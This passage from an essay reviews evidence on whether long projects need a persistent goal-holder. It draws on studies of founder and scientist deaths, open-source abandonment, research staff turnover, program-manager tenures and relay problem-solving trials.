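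Deaths and replacements differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. A death can come when no one is ready to take over, whereas investors can wait to replace a leader until they have found a good candidate. Firms also seem to suffer when they lose a manager they wanted to keep. *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (Wang, 2019) studied young British firms whose senior managers got better outside opportunities because of a local business policy, and found that their departures hurt the firms considerably. A startup with venture capital also has investors on its board who want it to go public or find a buyer. They can hold that goal through a change of leader, which the other two employees of a three-person firm may not be able or willing to do.

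Companies that reach the stock market often change leaders but rarely change their line of business. *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2009) followed 50 companies from an early business plan to their public listing and then for about three more years. Only one changed its core business. At the listing, 72% of the chief executives had held the job since the business plan, and about three years later 44% had. Among all non-financial startups that listed in 2004, 7.5% had changed their line of business.

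This is good evidence that new people can keep pursuing a written target. It is weaker evidence that the target keeps the company on course, because the study, like the histories of famous projects, leaves out early failures. The companies were also about two years old at the time of the plan. In Chicago Booth's *Bet on the Horse*, Kaplan says that "raw start-ups" may be an exception, which fits the Norwegian finding that very young firms depend heavily on their founders. More recent work by Jang and Kaplan, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Should the ‘Jockey’ Come Before the ‘Horse’?* (2025), suggests that venture capitalists tend to put too much weight on founding teams.

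A stable business line is also weak evidence of what happens when the plan turns out to be wrong, which is the situation that matters most for the middle reading. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* is more relevant because it measures whether startups change, not just how much they sell. In US data, startups generally became less likely to change after they lost a founder, as we would expect if founders are the people who revise the plan. But this is only a correlation, and founders may tend to leave once a company has found a business that works and has less need to change.

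### Separating a leader's goal from a leader's skill

As in the kidney-drug example, when a founder dies, the firm loses her skill, contacts and unwritten knowledge along with her goal. Her shares also pass to people who may not understand the business, and the firm has to find a successor. To learn how much losing the goal itself mattered, we need to compare cases in which only some of these things change.

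Becker and Hvide (2015) compared the deaths of 142 chief executives who had founded their firms with those of 114 who had not. Both kinds of death leave a firm suddenly without a leader, but the founders' deaths reduced firms' survival more. The difference was significant only at the 7% level, though Monash Business School reports the same pattern in the larger study. Founders probably cared more about the long-run result, but they also owned more of the firm and had often shaped it around their own abilities. The comparison therefore rules out little besides the disruption of the transition as an explanation for the difference.

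Ownership alone seems to matter less than working in the firm. The harm came mostly from the deaths of founders who had worked there, and it was smaller when the founder had mainly provided money. A founder who only invests still gains if the firm does well years later, so a financial interest in the outcome is apparently not enough. Four years after the death, the founder's family still owned more than half of the firm on average, so many of these firms did badly even though they had an owner with a reason to care about their future. Firms in which a relative had been a part-owner from the beginning held up better, although there were few of them. Such a relative may have shared the founder's goal, or may just have known the business.

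Illness allows the reverse comparison, because the leader survives. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon studied Danish chief executives who were hospitalized. A sick executive still wants the firm to succeed and has the same shares, skills and contacts, but can't give the firm as much attention. According to Jenter and colleagues' summary of the results published in 2020, profitability and investment fell and financial distress became more likely. An earlier version, which Becker and Hvide cite, found that having a chief executive in the hospital for more than 30 days in a year lowered a firm's return on assets by about 1 percentage point.

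The same three researchers had found a decline of about 1 percentage point in the four years around a chief executive's death. If long illnesses and deaths do similar harm, much of the damage from a death could come from losing the leader's daily work, and little from losing someone who holds the goal. But the two studies measured different periods. A firm can also replace an executive who dies but may have to wait for one who is sick, which could make an illness unusually harmful for its length. The hospital results are good evidence that a leader's desire for the outcome doesn't help much if the leader can't act on it.

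Becker and Hvide found a similar effect on firms when a chief executive's spouse or child died, but it was smaller than when the executive died and was significant only for founders. The executive was still there, with the same knowledge and shares, so the firm had probably lost some of the executive's attention and perhaps some of their drive. Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to weakening a leader's motivation while leaving their abilities intact. But grief also impairs concentration, and it would do so even in a leader who cared only about this year's results.

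The most useful comparison for the middle reading would be someone who does the leader's work well without wanting the final outcome. Replacement chief executives may not qualify, even though they arrive years after the goal was set. Kaplan and colleagues observe that venture capitalists give new managers large equity stakes so that the managers will profit if the company succeeds. Investors evidently believe that leaders work better with a reason to care about the later result. The stake may give newcomers the goal. If so, the success of replacements shows that people can acquire goals quickly, but leaves open whether a firm could do without leaders who hold the goal.

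A proper study would have to vary the goal and the skill separately. It could start with several hundred long projects whose leaders were due to leave. Each departing leader would spend six months teaching a successor the work and introducing the main contacts. Researchers would then randomly assign half the successors to receive a large payment only if the project eventually succeeded, and the other half to receive the same expected amount for meeting annual targets. If 20% of projects succeed under annual targets, the study would need about 290 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. It would also have to record how each successor responded to surprises, because both groups might do equally well on projects that went exactly to plan.

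Even that study would test only whether the leader has to hold the goal, because the owners or the board could still want the outcome and redirect a leader who cared only about this year's targets. Testing the middle reading would require some projects whose owners also agreed to follow written rules and not intervene, which few investors would accept.

A cheaper study could compare founders who stay on after a larger company buys their startup. They often stay for a few years, some with a fixed payment and others with one that depends on later results. In both cases the company keeps the founder's knowledge and contacts, but the founder's financial reason to care differs. However, the buyer and founder choose the terms, and a founder who doubts the product will prefer the fixed payment. Researchers would need something outside the deal, such as a change in tax law, that pushed similar founders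 toward different terms.

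## Laboratories and software projects that lose a leading figure

A scientist's death is in one respect easier to study than a founder's, because the scientist's coauthors usually have their own laboratories, grants and skills. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) examined 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. These stars had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of US medical schools. The researchers matched almost all of the coauthors with similar scientists who had worked with a surviving star, and compared how the two groups' output changed.

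After a star scientist's death, coauthors' output fell by about 8%, or about 5% counting only papers they wrote without the star. Output here means the number of papers, with more weight given to those in journals whose articles other scientists often cite. The fall took three or four years to become clear, and output did not recover. Grief would probably have reduced output most at the start, so a slow decline fits better with coauthors gradually using up the star's last ideas, or with the loss beginning to matter when they next apply for a grant.

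### Skills, favors or ideas

A coauthor might lose several things when a star dies, and the researchers looked for signs of each. If the loss were a skill needed for a joint project, the people who had worked with the star most often or most recently should have suffered most. They did somewhat worse than other coauthors, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. On average, nine years had passed since a coauthor's last paper with the star, so the typical coauthor was not in the middle of a joint project.

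The effect of losing a star did not differ significantly when the star had ties to the grant panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, connected many other leading scientists, or had trained the coauthor. A larger loss in these cases would have suggested that stars also helped coauthors get grants or meet useful people. The researchers had no direct measure of influence over journal editors, so they could not rule out every kind of patronage.

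The evidence for ideas is stronger. PubMed, a database of biomedical research, labels each paper with standard subject terms, and the researchers used these to measure how closely a coauthor's work resembled the star's. Their estimates imply that output fell by about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and by 6% to 7% for the rest. A likely reason is that a new result is most useful to someone already working on the same problem. If a star finds an unexpected side effect of blocking a protein, a coauthor who studies that protein can design the next experiment around it, while a statistician who once helped the star with a trial probably can't. Coauthors' output also seemed to fall more when the star's work was highly cited, but not when the star was especially well funded.

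These results explain why one leading scientist can matter to many others for years. They don't show that the others needed someone who held a long-run goal, because a death, as with founders, removes the person's ability along with the goal. A brilliant colleague who planned to change subjects the next year could have supplied the same ideas.

### A research line can end while its field grows

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied everyone working on a star's problems, not only the star's coauthors. Their sample was 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, about half after a long illness. For each paper a star published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used PubMed's similarity measure to collect other papers on the same topic, whoever wrote them, and treated each collection as a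 "subfield." These subfields were small. For example, one paper from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory, on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles.

The researchers compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with about 31,000 similar ones whose star was still alive. They left out the stars' own papers, so the loss of those papers could not affect the results. After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Total output rose by about 5.2%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

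The total could rise despite the large decline in the collaborators' output because they had written only about 11% of the papers. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, the collaborators' output would fall from 11 papers to about 9, and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The earlier study counted everything a coauthor published, so its 5 to 8% is not comparable with the 20.7%, which may partly reflect collaborators moving to other topics.

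The extra papers were often influential. The number of outsiders' papers among the most-cited 1% for their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research and on ideas from elsewhere. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) reports that Azoulay regards this as gradual change rather than a scientific revolution.

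The two studies together suggest distinguishing a research line from a field. A research line is one continuing program, such as a laboratory's attempt to show that a particular protein causes kidney disease. A field is everyone working on kidney disease, whatever their approach. A line may depend heavily on its leader even if the field does not, because other people can answer the field's questions in ways the leader would never have tried.

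This matters for the middle reading. A field doesn't need any particular person to hold its goal, but it probably always contains many people who want to solve its problems, so its survival doesn't show that nobody needs to hold the goal. Most long projects that people pay for are also lines. If the founder of the kidney-drug company dies and her program collapses, a rival's drug may still reach patients, but that would be no use to her investors, who paid for her drug and not for progress in general.

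### How a persistent leader can hold a field back

If outsiders enter after a star dies, something probably kept them out before. Deliberate obstruction can't explain much of this, because in the five years before their deaths only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH grant panels and three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders mostly saw little point in challenging such an eminent figure. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited half of the stars, but by less than 4% after the deaths of the others. AEA's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019) adds that newcomers may stay away without anyone telling them to, because scientists in these areas have already agreed on which questions and methods are worthwhile.

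The star's collaborators may also keep newcomers out. Growth tended to be weaker in subfields where the collaborators held influential positions or received much of the funding, although some of these differences were uncertain. These are only correlations, since subfields that attract powerful scientists may differ in other ways.

The largest increases came in subfields where the star's research had been losing momentum. This resembles the rise in some companies' share prices after an old founder dies, and it is further evidence that a leader can keep pursuing a goal after it has stopped being productive. But age does not explain the pattern, because most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the effect for older stars was small and imprecisely estimated.

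It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The stars had presumably contributed much before their last few years, and the researchers suggest that keeping newcomers out can help a young field develop shared methods. They also doubt that the results apply where research depends on expensive equipment, because whoever controls the equipment can choose the successors. LIGO's field is an example, since an outsider with a better idea for detecting gravitational waves could not have tested it without a very costly detector.

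### When the loss is the partnership

The death of a less famous colleague can do lasting harm too. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used US tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died by age 60. They compared these inventors' surviving co-inventors with the co-inventors of similar inventors who had not died. Eight years after the death, the survivors' earnings were about 4% lower than they otherwise would have been, and their citation-weighted patent output was about 15% lower.

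To test whether the death had disrupted the whole firm or a wider professional network, the researchers checked inventors who had worked for the same employer but never shared a patent with the person who died, as well as the survivors' co-inventors. Neither group's results could explain the survivors' losses. Those losses were larger when the survivor had worked intensively with the person who died, and they mostly concerned patents the two might have produced together.

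Jaravel and colleagues call what the survivors lost "team-specific capital," meaning skills and knowledge that are useful only with a particular partner. They found that it builds up over several joint projects and does not come only from two people suiting each other from the start. One partner may learn, for instance, which of the other's guesses to trust. Closeness mattered more here than among the coauthors of star scientists, perhaps because most of those scientists already ran their own laboratories.

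Most of these inventors were not stars, and the researchers found that losing an unusually successful partner did not explain the average result. So, as with the early employees of startups, a long decline after a death is weak evidence that the person who died was the one keeping the work on target.

An employer can apparently repair some of the damage. Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022), in *Filling the Gap*, studied 845 unexpected deaths of inventors in Germany. Former collaborators became moderately less productive on average, but those who worked for the same employer as the dead inventor did not. These coworkers were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues argue that the employer, needing to keep its projects going, depends more on the people who already understand them, and that those people can then ask for better jobs and more resources.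 The promotions came before any effect on productivity could appear, so they were not simply a reward for producing more.

Here the company seems to supply part of what the middle reading assigns to a person, because it has a reason to continue the work and can put someone else in charge. The study doesn't report whether a manager wanted the final result or was only trying to meet the next deadline, so it can't settle whether a person had to hold the goal.

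### The dead scientist's own laboratory

All of these studies measure what survivors publish or patent, or how much a subfield produces. They rarely follow the unfinished project, which matters most here. *Superstar Extinction* is explicitly about other faculty members, not the students and postdocs in the star's laboratory, who depend on the principal investigator for money, space and often the choice of problem. Poege and colleagues come closest, because they follow the coworkers whom an employer would ask to continue the work. But those coworkers could patent as much as before even if the company dropped the dead inventor's project.

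When the head of a laboratory dies, funders' rules may decide what happens to it before anyone's commitment is tested. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large funder of American biomedical research, has a policy of supporting such a laboratory for up to two years, so that its members can finish research in progress and find other positions before the laboratory separates from the institute. If the laboratory then closes, that doesn't show that its members were unable to hold the goal, because a postdoc might have wanted to continue for ten years but had no money to do so.

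A successor may also have to learn a different job. According to *What's a postdoc to do?* (2026), a guide for people who run a laboratory temporarily, aspiring principal investigators get little or no training in managing one. Sometimes only part of a program gets a new leader. Akst reports in *Data after death* that after Ann Kelley of the University of Wisconsin–Madison died in 2007, a former postdoc took over one arm of her research, along with laboratory space and some of the staff.

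Larger groups can break up as well. In *Eshel Ben-Jacob* (2018), a colleague of the physicist recalls meeting Ben-Jacob's collaborators a few days after his death in 2015. They came from fields as different as linguistics and immunology, and many knew only a few of the others. The colleague expected the group to fragment without Ben-Jacob, which was a prediction rather than a record of what happened. Even if the group did break up, his death might not have been the reason. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* found that a star scientist's collaborators in one period tend not to work with each other in the next, and that stars' sudden deaths did not change how these networks developed.

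Grant applications could support a better study, because they state a project's aims in advance. Researchers could take the grants that were active when a principal investigator died, match them with similar grants whose investigator lived, and check which aims somebody eventually achieved. They would also need to record who took over and whether that person changed the aims. Otherwise, they could mistake a laboratory that published twenty papers on a new subject for one that successfully continued the original project.

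### Software projects after their main developers leave

With open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, researchers can follow the project itself, because its public history shows who made each change and when. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. It defined each project's main developers as the smallest group of people who were chief authors of at least half its files. In 57% of the projects, that group was one person.

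All the main developers had left at least once in 315 projects (16%). Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new person became a main developer after the last such departure.

| How the 128 surviving projects recovered | Share |
|---|---|
| One new main developer took over | 86% |
| Two or three new main developers took over | 14% |
| All the new main developers had contributed before | 52% |
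| All were newcomers | 41% |
| Both earlier contributors and newcomers took over | 7% |

The 41% probably overestimates how often projects survive. The researchers counted a developer as gone only if someone else was still changing the code at least a year later, so they would not have counted a project as abandoned if it stopped on the day its only main developer left. They also excluded projects whose descriptions said that nobody maintained them. On the other hand, some departures may have been long breaks. About 18% of main developers in their data had returned after more than a year of inactivity. *Myth* (2024) summarizes an earlier study of 18 projects that put a developer's chance of returning after abandoning a project at between 35% and 55%.

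These departures were not random, unlike most of the deaths in the other studies. A developer may leave because a better program has appeared or because little work remains. Projects that did not survive were typically about four years old when their main developers left, while those that survived were about three, so more of the non-surviving projects may have been nearly finished. But when the researchers read the descriptions of the 187 projects that had not survived, they found only one described as complete, and its developers still fixed bugs.

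Every project that survived had a new main developer, but this is not evidence for the middle reading, because a project counted as surviving only if it gained one. A project that did well through small contributions from hundreds of people, with no main developer, would count as a failure. The projects that did not survive had a median of 126 further changes after their main developers left, compared with 505 in those that did. So work often continued without a main developer, though there was much less of it. This difference is also hard to interpret, because people become main developers by making many changes.

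The new developers' reasons are more informative. Avelino and colleagues surveyed them, and 17 of the 33 who replied said they had contributed because they were using the software. Only five mentioned wanting to keep the project from ending. One had been struggling with bugs in a product that relied on the software and decided to fix them. People like this can keep a project useful for years by solving one immediate problem after another, which is evidence against the strong reading and perhaps also against the middle one. The researchers did not ask whether these developers later came to care about the project's long-term future.

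Five respondents who wanted to help said they had trouble getting permission to change the original code, in some cases because the people who could grant it had left. Others thought their project had never been in danger, because a company supported it.

Newcomers also see results much sooner in software than in most long-horizon work. Someone who fixes a bug in an abandoned program can use the improved version the same day, and so can everyone else who depends on it. A chemist who takes over the kidney drug in year six may not learn until year ten whether it helps anyone.

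## Staff records: short stays and narrow roles in research

The studies of deaths and abandoned software treat a main contributor's departure as an interruption, but in most university laboratories departures are routine because students and postdocs arrive expecting to leave. Publication databases give a rough idea of how much research comes from people who neither stay nor lead. They cover hundreds of thousands of scientists, few of whom historians will ever study.

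### How long scientists keep publishing

*Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) found that the time it took for half of a new cohort of scientists to leave their field fell from 35 years in the 1960s to five in the 2010s. The sample covered 71,164 astronomers, 20,704 ecologists and 17,646 robotics researchers, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams*. The study dated the start of a career from a scientist's first paper in the field's principal journal, according to The Scientist's *Scientists Don’t Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore*.

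The researchers treated the first author of each paper as its leader. The share of scientists who spent their whole career as supporting authors, never leading a paper, rose from 25% in the 1960s to 60%. Many of them specialize in areas such as electron microscopy or statistics, and Walsh considers their work critical.

Some of that rise is arithmetic, though. Each paper has one first author, so if every scientist is an author on only one paper, 50% will never lead when papers have two authors, and 80% will never lead when papers have five. Longer author lists and shorter careers would both raise the share of supporting authors even if laboratories divided their work as before.

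A broader study found less dramatic losses. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying Attrition in Science*, followed scientists in 38 mostly rich countries who published their first paper in 2000 or 2010. Combining the study's separate figures for men and women gives these shares:

| Years since first paper | Still publishing, 2000 cohort | Still publishing, 2010 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 64% |
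| 9 | 55% | 42% |
| 19 | 32% | Not yet known |

The two studies define leaving differently. An astronomer who switches to climate science and keeps publishing has left under one definition but not the other. Kwiek and Szymula also excluded anyone with fewer than two papers, which removes many of the shortest careers.

The decline between the two cohorts may be partly an artifact of how the study counted departures. It used publication records up to 2022 and counted scientists as having left if their last paper appeared in 2018 or earlier. A scientist from the 2000 cohort who paused in 2008 had 14 years to publish again and be counted as staying, whereas one from the 2010 cohort who paused in 2018 had only four. Most scientists in the data published at least once a year, so long pauses probably don't explain the whole gap. *Competition and survival in modern academia* (2025) found a similar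 change in theoretical high-energy physics. Nearly all authors who started before the 1980s were still active more than a decade later, compared with half or fewer by the 2010s.

In every version of the data, a minority of scientists stay for a long time. Of the scientists in the 2000 cohort who lasted ten years, about 62% were still publishing nine years later. A ten-year program that recruited at random from new scientists would lose roughly half of them but would still have plenty who could stay to the end.

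Publishing records can't show where the others went. Someone who stops writing papers may have moved to teaching, administration or industry. The founder of the kidney-drug company might have published nothing since leaving her university, so these databases would count her as having left science the year she committed herself to the drug.

The length of an employment contract is no better a guide to how long people stay. *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts* (Menard and Shinton, 2022) cites an estimate that a third of university researchers in the United Kingdom have been on temporary contracts for more than ten years. *There are alternatives* models a typical German university institute with six professors and 52 staff, 72% of whom have fixed-term contracts. If those contracts last 20 months on average, someone who stays six years will have had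 about four. Many of these people also have ambitions well beyond their current contract. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* notes that many students and postdocs still hope to become principal investigators.

Even perfect records of who stayed would do little to test the middle reading, because we would expect high staff turnover whether a few people hold the goal or nobody does. If one principal investigator runs a laboratory for 30 years and its eight junior positions each change hands every four years, 60 junior researchers will pass through, and more than 98% of the people who ever worked there will have been temporary. Yet the principal investigator, who could have held the goal, will have been there throughout.

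### Leading and supporting roles

Author order is a crude measure of who did what, but many journals now print a statement of each author's contribution, such as "A.B. designed the study; C.D. collected the data." In *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020), Carolin Haeussler and Henry Sauermann analyzed these statements for 12,964 articles and found that scientists specialize more in larger teams and in interdisciplinary ones. For example, the members of a team of three may all help with the design, the experiments and the writing, while someone in a team of twelve might only run the mass spectrometer.

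Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, used 89,575 such statements to study whether it matters how many members of a team lead. Software picked out the verbs in each statement, and the researchers grouped the 25 most common activities by how often the same person did both activities in a pair. One group was conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing. They counted anyone who did at least one of these as a lead author, and everyone else as support. The "L-ratio" is the share of the team who are lead authors.

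On a paper with five authors, one might conceive the study and write it up, another supervise, two run experiments and one provide samples. The first two lead, so the L-ratio is 0.4 and the team is "tall," meaning that fewer than half its members lead. If one of the experimenters also helped interpret the results, the ratio would rise to 0.6 and the team would be "flat."

Flat teams were more likely to write papers that combined topics in unusual ways. Tall teams more often developed existing ideas, and their papers received more citations in the first ten years but fewer after twenty. The pattern also appeared after controlling for team size and comparing the same scientist's work on different teams, so it isn't just that original people prefer flat teams.

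This is mild evidence that unusual work benefits from having more people think about what the project is for. But Xu and colleagues say the causes are unclear, and causation could easily run the other way. The leader of a project that applies a known method to a new protein can list the tasks in advance and hand them out, but when nobody knows what the tasks are, more people have to help work them out, and more of them end up as lead authors. Leading a paper also doesn't require a goal that lasts longer than the paper. A postdoc who conceives and writes a study in 18 months and then leaves counts as a leader here, but still has a bounded role in a ten-year program.

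The number of scientists who play only supporting roles is uncertain. Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to infer the roles for 16.4 million papers from data such as each author's career history. The model identified lead authors with 79% precision, and its estimates of the L-ratio correlated at 0.66 with the ratios from contribution statements. By these estimates, tall teams wrote 50% of papers in 1950 and 70% in 2015.

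*Not Just Large* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied the same definition to 150,817 papers, all with statements, and got very different results. Only 19.9% of American papers came from tall teams, compared with 45.0% in China. Between 2009 and 2016, teams also became flatter in every country studied. That trend may be compatible with a long-run rise in tall teams since 1950, but the levels in the two studies are hard to reconcile. PLOS ONE supplied about two-thirds of the statements in the earlier study, where its average L-ratio was 0.43. PLOS journals supplied most of the papers in the later study, where half of all papers outside East Asia had a ratio above 0.75. Because the sources overlap so much, the most likely explanation is that the two programs classified the statements differently, since a single verb can change a team's category, as in the five-author example.

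The statements may be unreliable, since the senior author often decides what they say. Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, found a way to infer who wrote what without them. Scientists in mathematical fields often write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and define their own shortcuts for symbols they use a lot. If a shortcut in a joint paper also appears in one author's earlier work, that author probably wrote some of the paper. Across 411,808 papers, first authors focused more on technical sections such as methods and results, while last authors, often the senior supervisors, focused more on introductions and discussions.

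The method misses some junior scientists, because a student writing a first paper has no earlier shortcuts to match. The researchers could also check their ranking of contributors against detailed editing histories for only two papers, where it did moderately well. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the person who has been in the laboratory longest explains why a question matters and newer people work out the answer. It would fit the middle reading well, except that an introduction may only reflect what a senior scientist thinks reviewers want to hear.

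### What turnover costs

If long-horizon work depended on most staff holding its goal, organizations that constantly replaced people should perform much worse than those that kept them. The best evidence on this comes from companies, few of which do research. Two large reviews of that evidence disagree about how much turnover hurts performance.

Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, combined 48 samples and found an average correlation of −0.03 between turnover and performance. Park and Shaw, in *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance*, published the same year, combined 110 samples and found −0.15. If a company's turnover is one standard deviation above average, which is higher than at about 84% of companies, we would expect its performance to be around the 49th percentile with a correlation of −0.03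 and around the 44th with −0.15.

The reviews differ partly because they cover different research. Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2017), in *Collective turnover*, compared the three reviews published in 2013 and found more than 90 papers that only one of them had included. Their own review of 159 studies also found that turnover is associated with worse performance, and that the link is more negative when managers leave. The first review had found similar results, with a correlation of −0.08 for managers and −0.12 when researchers measured quality and safety.

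These correlations are small compared with the harm that young firms suffer when a founder dies, but the two findings are compatible. A turnover rate counts every departure equally, and most people who leave a large company are fairly easy to replace. Companies also choose how much turnover to accept. A fast-food chain can tolerate a rate that would ruin a design firm, because it has designed jobs that a new employee can learn in a week. The Army got its reactors built at Hanford even though a fifth of the construction workers left each month. So the weak correlations are evidence that organizations can often adapt to turnover, but they don't show that any given organization could double its turnover without much harm.

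One way to adapt to short stays is to write procedures down. Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman, in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), studied four years of monthly records from the stores of an American retail chain. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service. But turnover did no detectable harm in stores whose managers insisted on the company's standard procedures, while the harm was pronounced in stores that tolerated deviations. Managers who enforce procedures may be better in other ways too, so the procedures may not explain the whole difference.

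Ton and Huckman limited their conclusion to work that repeats known tasks. Some research is like that, such as the daily transfers in Lenski's bacteria experiment, which continued through decades of staff changes because each newcomer could follow the protocol. A procedure for unpacking boxes helps because somebody has already found a good way to do it. But when the kidney company's rats developed liver damage, nobody had yet found the right response, so new staff couldn't have learned it from a manual.

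### Handovers at the top

Some public programs limit how long their leaders stay, and others fail to keep them. DARPA, the US defense research agency, hires program managers for terms that usually last three to five years, on the theory that a deadline creates urgency and new people bring new ideas. Newcomers can also drop a predecessor's favorite project more easily than the predecessor could, which may bring some of the benefits that Azoulay and colleagues saw after the deaths of eminent scientists.

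A DARPA program is usually short enough for one or two managers to see it through, but longer aims have to pass from one program to the next. In 1963 J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing office, wrote a memo about linking distant computers in a network. He left the next year. Ivan Sutherland replaced him, and Robert Taylor took over in 1966. Taylor got the money for a network and recruited Lawrence Roberts to build it. The first two computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, exchanged a message in October 1969.

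Licklider, Sutherland and Taylor each ran the office for about three years or less. The idea of a network lasted because Taylor had come to share it, and Licklider stayed in touch with the researchers the office funded. The case is evidence against any claim that one leader must stay throughout, but not against the middle reading, since at every point there may well have been someone who wanted the network. It also has the same selection problem as Apollo, because it is a famous success.

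Managers of weapons programs have shorter tenures, and the programs have longer schedules. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on 39 major programs that had started since March 2001. The programs had been in development for an average of 37 months, and their managers' average tenure in that time was about 17 months, less than half of what Pentagon policy called for. The GAO argued that this turnover makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for results. In June 2025 it reported that the expected time from a major program's start to its first usable delivery averaged almost 12 years.

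Dividing 12 years by these tenures gives a rough estimate of how many times a program would change leaders, assuming the first leader starts with the program and every later one serves an average term.

| Leader | Length of term | Handovers in a 12-year program |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons program manager, GAO's 2008 average | 17 months | 8 |
| DARPA program manager, middle of the usual range | 4 years | 2 |
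| Director of Naval Reactors | 8 years | 1 |

Eight handovers is probably an overestimate. Some managers were still in the job when the GAO counted, so their terms were incomplete, and some programs were too new for anyone to have managed them for long. The 12-year figure also comes from a different set of programs, 17 years later. But even if typical managers stayed for three years, a program would change hands three times before it delivered anything.

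The GAO's figures don't show whether short tenures cause the cost overruns and delays that are common in these programs, because they don't compare the results of programs with long and short tenures. Even that comparison could mislead, as it did with startup founders, since a program's problems may be the reason its manager leaves. In a 2005 study, the GAO found that leading companies tended to keep project managers in place until a product was finished, but also that they settled on achievable requirements before starting. Pentagon managers often inherited requirements that nobody could meet with the money available, and staying longer would not have fixed that.

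Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the nuclear reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, is the usual example of the benefits of long tenure. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than three decades. When he left in 1982, President Reagan signed an order giving his successors eight-year terms, and Congress later made the arrangement permanent. Six directors served from 1982 to January 2024, averaging about seven years each. One of them, John Richardson, left after less than three years to become head of the Navy.

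The office has an excellent safety record, but many things besides the director's term could explain it. It has an unusually narrow mission, controls its reactors from design to disposal, and chooses and trains its people with great care. There is no way to tell from one office which of these matters most. Even eight years is short compared with the work. The reactor core in a modern attack submarine is meant to last about 33 years, so the director who approves a new design will leave the job long before anyone knows whether the core lasts that long. After that, the program has to rely on records, inspections and engineers who spend their careers there.

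Most weapons programs also have people who stay longer than the official in charge. A fighter jet's government manager may change every few years while engineers at the company building it work on the same aircraft for decades, and some members of Congress defend the program for as long as it employs their voters. Tenure figures for program managers don't include these people. But these people may want different things. An engineer may want an aircraft that wins battles, while the company can profit from one that doesn't, and a legislator may mainly want the factory to stay open. A program can therefore last for decades with several persistent supporters, none of whom holds the goal the government is paying for.

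## Trials that split long work into short shifts, with people and with AI agents

Experimenters can replace the people working on a task every few minutes, rather than every few years as laboratories and weapons programs do, and can control what each newcomer learns about the goal. A few groups have run such trials with people. Developers of AI agents have to do something similar, because an agent can run out of memory long before it finishes a large project.

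### People who work for ten minutes or three hours

In 2018 Ought, a research nonprofit, asked volunteers to solve programming puzzles in relay. Shlegeris (2017) had proposed the game after reading Christiano's ideas about building capable AI systems out of many small pieces of work. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require code, and started writing code and notes. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the code and notes. The relay ended when a player found an answer that the website accepted.

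Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, report that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and the organizers thought that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes for each. The relay seems to have done poorly, but 15 of the problems had at most five players, the players had little practice at dividing up problems for strangers, and the organizers didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone.

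Much of the trouble came from the notes. One player recalled needing a whole turn to read a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began to label their notes so that others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up. The longest relay passed through 41 players, or almost seven hours of work, and failed, probably because of an error in a single line of code that nobody could find in a ten-minute turn.

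In these relays, the problem statement and the website's automatic check kept the goal clear, so every player could see exactly what the answer had to satisfy. The players mainly lacked the understanding that someone builds up by working on a problem for an hour. The check could reject a wrong answer, but it couldn't locate the mistake. A ten-year program that kept its written target but replaced its staff too quickly might fail in the same way, and an observer could wrongly conclude that it failed because nobody wanted the result enough.

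A Project Euler problem has one right answer, so the players never had to revise the target. A group at Stanford hired specialists online to study less predictable work. On a design task whose steps the researchers could lay out in advance, teams with a fixed workflow took an average of 13 hours, compared with almost 24 for teams that managed themselves (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2014, *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*).

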